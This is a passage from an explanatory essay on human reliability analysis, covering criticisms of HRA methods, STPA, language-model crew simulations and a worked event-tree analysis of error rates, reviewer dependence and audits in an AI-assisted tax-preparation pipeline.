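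Most of the teams' predictions followed the actual order of difficulty, a better result than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, and some analysts had also learned from the earlier study. All nine teams correctly identified the last task as the easiest, although their estimates for it varied the most. Three crews are far too few to show which of those estimates was right.

The two SPAR-H teams agreed less with each other than teams using the other methods did. But teams that estimated similar probabilities sometimes gave different reasons for them. If two consultants both tell a bank that 5 percent of its memos will be wrong, but one blames complex accounts and the other short deadlines, their agreement does not help the bank decide what to change.

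### People as components

The engineer E. M. Dougherty and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel criticized early HRA for treating people much like equipment. Unlike a valve, a person has goals and can notice their own mistakes. French and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis: A Review and Critique*, consider later methods only a partial improvement. They point to evidence that people may take less care when the equipment around them becomes safer.

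A defender of the methods can reply that estimating an error rate does not require a theory of the mind. An insurer can estimate how often drivers crash without treating them as car parts. This works as long as behavior stays about the same, but a change in the system can change how people behave. In Lijo's model of a reviewer, for example, better drafts lead the reviewer to check less and become more likely to miss any given error.

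This criticism is weaker for a step done by AI, because a fixed model does not become careless after a long run of correct answers, and a firm can measure the model's error rate on thousands of tasks. But the person who reviews the model's work adapts to a system whose error rate can change with each new version, so the criticism is stronger there.

### Error as a later judgment

French and colleagues also argue that "error" is a social judgment, often made with hindsight. The crews who started bleed and feed too late may have acted sensibly on the readings they had. The number of failures also depends on how the analyst defines failure. In the American study, three of four crews failed to isolate the leaking generator within the 40-minute limit in the complex emergency, but fewer might have failed with a longer limit.

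The usual reply is that HRA analysts set the limit of acceptable performance before the work begins and apply it to the result, without blaming anyone. This is convincing for tasks with a clear tolerance, such as copying a debt figure, but less so for a memo's account of a borrower's prospects, which two experienced officers may judge differently.

Rerunning an AI does not resolve such disagreements, so the criticism remains as strong as before for AI steps that require judgment.

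### Conditions that interact

Critics also object to multiplying PSFs as if they were independent. In the hardest task of the American study, for example, the experimenters rated lack of time as one of the crews' difficulties, but noted that crews with more training would have had enough time. Separate penalties for time and training would therefore overlap.

Multiplying the effects of PSFs is only an approximation, and some methods use other rules. IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases from most of its PSFs. If two conditions each triple the error rate, adding the increases gives five times the original rate, while multiplying gives nine times. Neither rule can be right for every pair of conditions.

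Repeated testing does more to answer this criticism than any of the others. Eight conditions with two settings each make 256 combinations. A bank could run its model on 100 sets of accounts in every combination, or 25,600 runs, and use the measured rates without any multipliers. By comparison, Zimolong had 48 people for 12 combinations. However, the bank would have to repeat the test for each new model, and it could not test its reviewers this way.

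### Context and base rates

Some critics argue that an analyst should begin with the context instead of a base rate for the task. In the simpler version of CREAM, Hollnagel's method, the analyst rates nine general conditions, such as the quality of the organization and the number of simultaneous goals. The ratings place the person in one of four "control modes", each with a range of error probabilities. The range is 0.001 to 0.1 for someone who follows known procedures, and 0.1 to 1 for someone who acts almost at random.

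The Halden results support this view. The task of isolating the leaking generator was defined the same way in both versions, but no crew failed when the indicators worked and half failed when some did not. No single base rate could describe both situations. But Kirwan's results suggest that adjusted base rates can be roughly right for routine work. CREAM's own ranges are also too wide for many decisions.

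A firm can measure how an AI step is affected by any context it can reproduce, such as blurred scans or missing pages. This makes the criticism less serious for known conditions, but not for those nobody has thought to test. If all the test accounts list their debts clearly, even 10,000 runs will not show how often the model misses a lease in a footnote.

### Teams

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that HRA studies one operator and one task, whereas nuclear accidents come from team failures. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew kept to a wrong explanation for nearly 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, a senior engineer's authority kept operators from voicing their concerns.

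The description of HRA is somewhat overstated. Both simulator studies defined each event as a failure of the whole crew, so a crew succeeded if one member corrected another's error. But the Halden crews responded to the same emergencies in quite different ways, and most methods have no explicit way to model those differences.

Xiao and colleagues used language models to simulate the two accidents. Three AI agents with different levels of authority played members of each crew, while the program supplied events from the historical timeline. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, close to the real crew's 138.

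This match is weak evidence that the simulation can predict how a team will behave. A hidden moderator corrected agents that recovered in a historically implausible way, and the simulation covered only about 150 minutes, so if the moderator prevented an early recovery, the simulated delay had to be fairly close to the real one. The researchers also wrote tendencies such as deference to authority into the agents' instructions, and the underlying model's training data probably included accounts of both accidents. Even so, the pass rates for face validity, meaning whether the behavior looked realistic, were only 43.5 percent for Three Mile Island and 52.6 percent for Chernobyl. A better test would include crews that avoided an accident, to see whether their simulated outcomes differ from those of crews that failed.

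The criticism about teams is more serious when several people and AI systems pass work back and forth. A firm can run a team made up only of AI agents thousands of times and count the failures without modeling each conversation, but it can't do this once a person joins the team.

### Organizational causes

French and colleagues also object that HRA concentrates on operators and neglects the organizations they work for. Their project examined 61 failures in drinking water distribution and found 172 contributing conditions, of which 65 were human errors and 62 were latent design errors. The rest were physical or environmental causes, or the actions of customers and other outsiders. An analysis limited to operators' errors would have missed most of these conditions. French and colleagues also cite the bank Société Générale, where human checks failed to detect a trader's dubious investments and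 the bank lost about €4.9 billion.

An analyst can include some organizational problems through performance shaping factors (PSFs) such as training and work processes. But one management decision can affect many PSFs at once, while most methods rate them separately for each task.

This problem is greater in a mixed pipeline. Suppose managers at the bank switch to a cheaper model and, because they expect it to save time, give each analyst twice as many memos to review. The drafts may get worse in the same week that analysts start checking them less thoroughly, and testing the model would reveal only the decline in the drafts.

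### A method without probabilities

Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 1986 experiment with separately written programs, later developed a different approach called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as intended, because the parts interact in an unsafe way. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work. For each control action, such as approving a memo, the analyst looks for four kinds of problem:

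- **Someone does not take a necessary action.** The bank analyst does not reject a draft with a wrong debt figure.
- **Someone takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances.** The analyst approves a draft based on last year's accounts.
- **The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The senior officer signs before the analyst's corrections arrive.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The analyst checks the first page of figures and skips the rest.

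The analyst then asks how each problem could arise. For instance, the bank's instructions may tell the model to leave leases out of the debt figure, while the analyst believes they are included. The model follows its instructions and the analyst correctly confirms that the memo matches the model's figure, but the memo understates the debt. An event tree that scored each step against its own instructions would record both steps as successes.

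STPA can include managers, software suppliers and regulators in the same diagram, so it addresses the organizational criticism better than most HRA methods do. It also needs no error rates. But the bank could not tell from a list of 50 unsafe interactions whether a second reviewer or a better extraction model would prevent more wrong memos. The bank could use STPA to find the problems and then estimate probabilities for those it has data on.

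### The defense that ranking is enough

French and colleagues distinguish two uses of HRA. In summative use, the analyst estimates a failure rate to support a decision such as whether to license a plant. In formative use, the analyst identifies and roughly ranks possible errors so that the organization can improve its design and management. They think formative use is probably the more valuable, and it requires less accuracy.

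The tests partly support this defense. Most teams in the American study ranked the tasks reasonably well, but many at Halden did not, even though the predictions as a group mostly followed the real order. This suggests a bank should have several people rank its weak points separately and then combine the rankings. Combining them would not correct a mistake everyone made, such as the common tendency to underestimate the hardest tasks.

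The defense is weaker for a mixed pipeline, where the figures for people and AI come from different sources. If the bank measures its model's error rate but relies on experts to estimate its staff's, and those experts are as optimistic as many analysts were at Halden, it may rank the AI step too high on its list.

### Better data

Newer databases may reduce reliance on judgment. The NRC's SACADA system records how crews perform during simulator training, and South Korea's HuREX project extracts error rates from simulator recordings. The NRC has also assembled IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of simulator and operational records, experimental results and expert estimates. It used most of this material to develop IDHEAS-ECA.

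Pooling results from many plants gives larger samples, but an average can hide differences between crews and scenarios. Low error rates are also hard to confirm. Boring and colleagues doubt that even 1,000 simulator trials would be enough to test a prediction of one error in 1,000, and few plants could run that many.

An AI step is much easier to test. If a model makes 14 errors on 14,000 different sets of accounts, its error rate is 0.001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0017. The bank would still need data on the human steps. Like SACADA, it could collect this data during training, using memos with planted errors.

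### Language models as analysts

Researchers have also begun to use language models for parts of an HRA. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Shen and others that combines a language model with a structured database to estimate base error rates. They note that researchers had evaluated earlier uses of language models in safety-critical fields only qualitatively or on invented scenarios, without a systematic comparison with accident records. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, a language model acting as analyst reads the simulated conversations and calculates five measures of team performance, such as how often members keep concerns to themselves. Because of the simulation's weaknesses, this cannot show how well a model would analyze a real crew.

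A stronger test would give a language model the same information as the human analysts in the simulator studies and compare its predictions with the crews' results. The scenarios would have to be new, because the Halden and American results have been public for years and a model may have learned them in training. Researchers could run the model many times to see how much its estimates vary, which is difficult with human analysts. Consistent estimates could still be wrong, for example if the model chose the same wrong THERP table every time.

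## A worked analysis of an AI-assisted tax return

Suppose a tax firm uses AI to prepare returns for individuals. The AI extracts figures from the client's documents and applies the tax rules. A junior preparer reviews the draft, then a partner reviews and signs it. The firm wants to estimate how often it will file a materially wrong return, meaning one that misstates the tax by more than a threshold the firm set in advance.

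All the inputs are round numbers chosen to make the method easy to follow. They don't describe any real firm or model.

| Event | Illustrative probability |
|---|---:|
| The AI makes a material error in extraction | 0.02 |
| The AI makes a material error in applying the rules | 0.03 |
| The junior, working independently, misses an error | 0.10 |
| The partner, working independently, misses an error | 0.10 |

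The analysis starts from the documents the client supplied, so it leaves out income the client never mentioned. If clients left out income on 1 return in 100 and nobody asked about it, every failure probability below would rise by about 0.01. A better model or another reviewer of the same documents would not reduce this added risk.

### The event tree

The tree branches first on extraction, which succeeds on 98 percent of returns. Each of those branches then splits on the rules, which the AI applies correctly on 97 percent of returns whether or not the figures are right. This gives four kinds of draft:

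- **Correct:** 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506
- **Wrong figures only:** 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194
- **Wrong rules only:** 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0294
- **Both wrong:** 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

The draft is therefore wrong with probability 0.0494. From each wrong draft, one branch leads to the junior catching the error and correcting the return, and the other leads to the partner, who either catches it or signs. The firm files a wrong return only if the AI errs and both reviewers miss it:

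P(failure) = 0.0494 × junior's miss probability × partner's miss probability

The tree assumes that a reviewer who finds one error on a return also finds any others. For now, it also assumes that nobody introduces an error into a correct draft.

### The effect of dependence

THERP's high level of dependence raises a miss probability of 0.10 to 0.55. The table shows the results when high dependence affects neither check, only the partner's, or both.

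| Dependence | Junior misses | Partner misses | Wrong returns filed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| High between the reviewers | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.0027 |
| High at both checks | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0149 |

A firm that files 10,000 returns a year would expect about 5, 27 or 149 wrong ones, depending on how dependent the checks are. With the same AI and the same staff, high dependence at both checks makes failure thirty times as likely as it would be if the checks were independent. High dependence is also the most realistic assumption for an office where the junior starts by reading the AI's draft and the partner reads a return the junior has approved.

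The 0.10 comes from THERP's table for checkers, so raising it to 0.55 may count some of the draft's influence twice. But the result is close to other estimates. Swain and Guttmann give a miss probability of 0.5 for a technician who reads out instructions and checks the work while a teammate carries them out. The physicians who reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients missed two-thirds of the errors.

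Dependence matters less in some systems. The Handbook analyzes a system of three valves that needs one particular valve and at least one of the other two to work. High dependence among the technician's tasks raises the failure probability only from 0.011 to 0.014, because a mistake on the essential valve is enough to cause failure. The tax firm fails only when three things go wrong in a row, so its failure probability depends heavily on how much each failure raises the chance of the next.

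### Comparing remedies

The firm could buy a better model, add a reviewer, or have the junior work out the figures from the client's documents before seeing the draft. The table's baseline is high dependence at both checks.

| Remedy | Wrong returns filed |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.0149 |
| Halve both AI error rates | 0.0075 |
| Add a third reviewer, also highly dependent | 0.0082 |
| Junior works from the documents first, which restores independence | 0.0027 |

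The figure for a third reviewer follows from the dependence equation but is optimistic. Swain and Guttmann allow no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task, which would leave the failure probability at 0.0149. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

The figure for the junior holds only if working separately restores independence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for and against this. It uses 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. It compares people who received AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The separate procedure was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5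 percentage points overall.

However, the second person was a poor defense against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person also disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time, even though they had never seen its answer.

A junior working separately on a tax return would probably share few of the AI's misreadings but more of its mistakes about the rules. If working separately lowered the junior's miss probability only to 0.30, the failure probability would be 0.0082, the same as with a third reviewer. Working separately would have to lower the miss probability below about 0.28 to reduce the failure probability more than halving the AI's error rates would.

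The remedies also take different amounts of time. To decide whether extra time is worthwhile, Lijo proposes a "break-even defect cost", which is the extra time per task divided by the number of errors it prevents per task. If working from the documents takes the junior an extra hour per return and prevents 0.0122 wrong returns, the firm spends about 82 hours for each wrong return it avoids. This is worthwhile only if a wrong return costs the firm more than 82 hours of the junior's work. A third review of 20 minutes would take about 50 hours per wrong return avoided if the dependence equation is right, and would never be worthwhile if THERP's rule is right.

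Stein recommends reserving independent review for conclusions where a missed error would be serious enough to justify the cost. The tax firm might reserve it for returns with large amounts at stake or unusual deductions.

### Separating extraction errors from rule errors

The calculation so far treats all errors alike, but the Handbook's tax example suggests that a second look catches arithmetic slips far more often than misread instructions. The junior can compare an extracted wage figure with the employer's statement, so low dependence is a reasonable assumption for that check and gives a miss probability of 0.145. High dependence still applies to rule errors, because the junior has only the AI's interpretation to work from.

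| Type of error | AI errs | Junior misses | Partner misses | Wrong returns filed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extraction | 0.02 | 0.145 | 0.55 | 0.0016 |
| Rules | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0091 |
| Total | | | | 0.0107 |

Rule errors account for 60 percent of the AI's errors but 85 percent of the failures. Eliminating extraction errors would lower the failure probability only to 0.0091, whereas cutting rule errors by a factor of ten would lower it to 0.0025.

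Having a tested program apply the rules can reduce rule errors. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each computed line. They ran each program on returns with known answers, had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value, and then tested the finished program on returns it had never processed.

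When GPT-6 with web search calculated the test returns itself, it got every line right on 66 percent of them. The program it wrote and repaired got every line right on all of them. Repair mattered more for some models. A program that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one attempt was right on 52.5 percent of returns, and versions it revised after seeing test results were right on 85 or 95 percent, depending on how it revised them.

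The perfect score does not show that the true error rate is as low as the illustrative 0.03. Han and colleagues describe 51 test returns, but the programs' scores are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests there were 40. No errors in 40 returns is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.07, more than twice the illustrative rate.

A program also can't determine which facts matter. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, traced 85 percent of the faulty models from leading agents to misreading or poor professional judgment, and only 13 percent to errors in building or delivering the model. A program would correctly calculate a home office deduction for a room that didn't qualify. If the program removed only half of the material rule errors, the failure probability would be about 0.0061.

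### Correct drafts that the junior spoils

If the junior also introduces a material error into 1 percent of correct drafts, and the partner misses 55 percent of these errors too, the failure probability increases by 0.9506 × 0.01 × 0.55, or about 0.005. It rises from 0.0149 to 0.0202, or from 0.0107 to 0.0159 when the two types of error are separated.

The junior may spoil more than the assumed 1 percent of correct drafts. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, people who first disagreed with a correct AI answer adopted it only 34 percent of the time. By their figures, people rejected about 18 percent of the AI's correct answers overall. Many of those questions were harder to settle than a line on a tax form, but if the junior spoiled more than about 6.6 percent of correct drafts, the firm would file more wrong returns than if it filed the AI's drafts unreviewed.

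Having the junior work from the documents first carries this risk, since someone who has already calculated a figure may defend it. If the remedy restored independence but raised the spoiling rate from 1 to 5 percent, the failure probability would be about 0.029, worse than with no remedy. The firm could instead have software list the differences between the junior's figures and the AI's, and have the partner settle them. In the separate procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, the second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right. That procedure adds work, because 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

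### Varying the inputs

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how much the result depends on them. For human error probabilities above 0.01, the Handbook suggests a lower bound of one-fifth of the estimate and an upper bound of two to five times it. Applied to the AI's error probabilities, the widest version of this rule gives ranges of 0.004 to 0.10 for extraction and 0.006 to 0.15 for rules.

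Tests of current models suggest that the illustrative rates are optimistic. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 invented taxpayers whose returns cover 63 tax issues. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right on 81.8 percent of returns, the highest share of any model tested. It was therefore wrong on about 18 percent, compared with the 4.9 percent assumed here. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field right, at 64.0 percent.

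These cases are probably harder than a typical client's return. The designers chose them to cover many rules, and the agents had to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing information within a 30-minute limit. Some of the wrong outcomes may also have been too small to count as material. The table therefore uses 0.18 as the upper limit for rule errors.

Extraction is harder to compare. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including tax forms. The best system, which the researchers' own company sells, scored 95.6 percent on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing values. This score is a rate per value, whereas the 0.02 is a rate per return. If a return needed 30 values and 4.4 percent were wrong at random, 74 percent of returns would contain an error. Most errors might be immaterial, and they probably cluster in difficult documents,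 but the firm can't assume that 0.02 is safe.

The table changes one input at a time, starting from high dependence at both checks and a failure probability of 0.0149.

| Input | Range | Wrong returns filed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extraction error | 0.004 to 0.10 | 0.010 to 0.038 |
| Rule error | 0.006 to 0.18 | 0.008 to 0.059 |
| Either reviewer's basic miss probability | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.014 to 0.020 |
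| Dependence at either check | Zero to complete | 0.003 to 0.027 |
| Correct drafts the junior spoils | 0 to 0.05 | 0.015 to 0.041 |

The failure probability is very uncertain. Even with dependence fixed at the high level, it is about 0.003 when the AI error rates and both basic miss probabilities are set to their lowest values, and about 0.15 when they are set to their highest. The firm could not use 0.0149 to set a reserve for penalties or to promise clients a particular accuracy.

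Some comparisons are more reliable, because the AI's error rate multiplies every result and so cancels out when one result is divided by another. Dependence at both checks makes failure thirty times as likely whether 1 percent or 20 percent of drafts are wrong. The ratio does depend on the reviewers, and is higher when they are better. It is about 110 if each would independently miss 5 percent of errors, and 2.25 if each would miss half.

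The case for having the junior work from the documents first also holds at any AI error rate, provided that this restores independence and does not increase spoiling. Let *m* be the junior's miss probability when independent and *a* the degree of dependence on the draft. Restoring independence does more than halving the AI's error rates if:

*m* < *a* / (1 + *a*)

At high dependence (*a* = 0.5), this holds if the junior working alone would miss less than a third of errors. If *m* is 0.10, it holds when *a* is above about 0.11, which includes moderate dependence but not low dependence. A firm whose juniors already check drafts skeptically would gain more from a better model.

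Rule errors remain the main cause of failure unless extraction errors are nearly four times as common. They would still be the main cause with error rates of 0.10 for extraction and 0.03 for rules, but not if the extraction rate were at the top of its range and the rule rate at the bottom.

Halving the AI's error rates and adding a third reviewer are too close to rank with confidence. Halving the error rates came out ahead earlier, but the order reverses if the junior introduces errors into 1 percent of correct drafts. The failure probability is then 0.0129 with halved error rates and 0.0111 with a third reviewer, who can also catch the junior's errors. If we followed THERP and gave no credit for a third checker, halving the error rates would again be the better option.

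### Measuring the firm's own rates

In the sensitivity analysis, dependence and the rate of rule errors both have a large effect, so the firm should replace its guesses for these first. It needs to know how its reviewers perform on AI drafts, separately for each type of error.

#### Planted errors

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues proposed drills that test whether people can recognize mistakes in AI advice, and argued that these drills should become standard practice (*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, 2024). For its own drills, the tax firm would need to plant both wrong figures and misapplied rules.

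Suppose the firm wants to know whether its juniors miss 10 percent of errors or 30 percent. If it plants *n* errors and juniors miss each one independently with probability *m*, the chance that they miss at least *c* of them is:

P(*c* or more missed) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from *c* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of *n*. With 25 planted errors, the firm could conclude that the miss rate is 30 percent rather than 10 percent if juniors miss six or more. If the true rate is 10 percent, this conclusion will be wrong 3 percent of the time. If the true rate is 30 percent, the firm will reach the right conclusion 81 percent of the time. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 5 percent at either rate, it needs 41 planted errors and a threshold of eight misses.

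The two types of error have different miss probabilities, so the firm needs 41 errors of each type. It would need about 62 errors in each group to detect a difference between juniors who read the draft first and miss 30 percent and juniors who start from the documents and miss 10 percent. If the difference is as large as the one in the event tree, 55 percent against 10 percent, about 20 errors in each group would be enough.

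The firm could save time by planting several errors in one return, but finding an obvious error might change how carefully the junior looks for others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested a related question on AI systems that reviewed scientific papers with four planted errors each. The systems detected 47 percent of errors when the most serious of the other errors was subtle, 50 percent when it was clear and 45 percent when it was blatant, and a fuller analysis found no significant effect. However, because every paper had four errors, the test could not show whether the presence of other errors matters. The result is also weak evidence about people, so planting one error per return is safer.

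A firm that only plants errors in drafts can't measure how often reviewers spoil correct work. Litvak did not count false alarms when testing AI reviewers on psychology papers, so a firm that copied that design would not learn this rate. The firm should also give juniors some unaltered drafts that it has already verified, and count how many they make worse.

#### Blind double review

The firm can also have two juniors review the same drafts without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose that in 500 drafts, one finds 20 errors and the other finds 18, with 15 found by both. The first junior found 15 of the second's 18 errors, which suggests a miss probability of 0.17, and the second found 15 of the first's 20, which suggests 0.25. The estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15, or 24 errors. The juniors found 23 between them, so they both missed about one.

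This method uses real errors, so the firm doesn't have to invent any. But it assumes that the juniors' misses are independent. If both juniors tend to miss the same errors, the estimated miss probabilities will be too low. They also read the same AI draft, so the method is least reliable for the rule errors that matter most.

#### Sampled audits

An audit can find errors that every reviewer missed. The firm selects filed returns at random and has an experienced preparer redo each one from the client's documents, without seeing the filed version. The firm then investigates any difference. The audit measures the failure rate directly, so the firm can compare it with the rate from the event tree.

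Lijo gives a formula for the number of audits without a single error that would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is no higher than *q*:

Number of audits = ln(20) / −ln(1 − *q*), or about 3/*q*

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.0149 would take about 200 clean audits, and ruling out 0.0027 would take about 1,100. A smaller number of audits is more useful when they find errors. If 3 out of 200 returns were wrong, the estimated failure rate would be 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3 percent. The firm could also trace each wrong return through its drafts to see whether the AI or the junior introduced the error, and who missed it.

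One auditor may miss some errors, so the firm could run several AI reviewers on the audited returns and have the auditor investigate what they flag. In Litvak's test, the AI reviewers' combined findings caught 93 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single reviewer.

Stein recommends tracking, between audits, how often reviewers change or disagree with the AI's output and how many planted errors they catch. A decline in either could be an early sign that reviewers are relying on the AI too much. But if juniors change fewer drafts after a model update, the AI may be making fewer errors. The firm would need the results on planted errors to tell whether the AI has improved or the juniors are relying on it too much.
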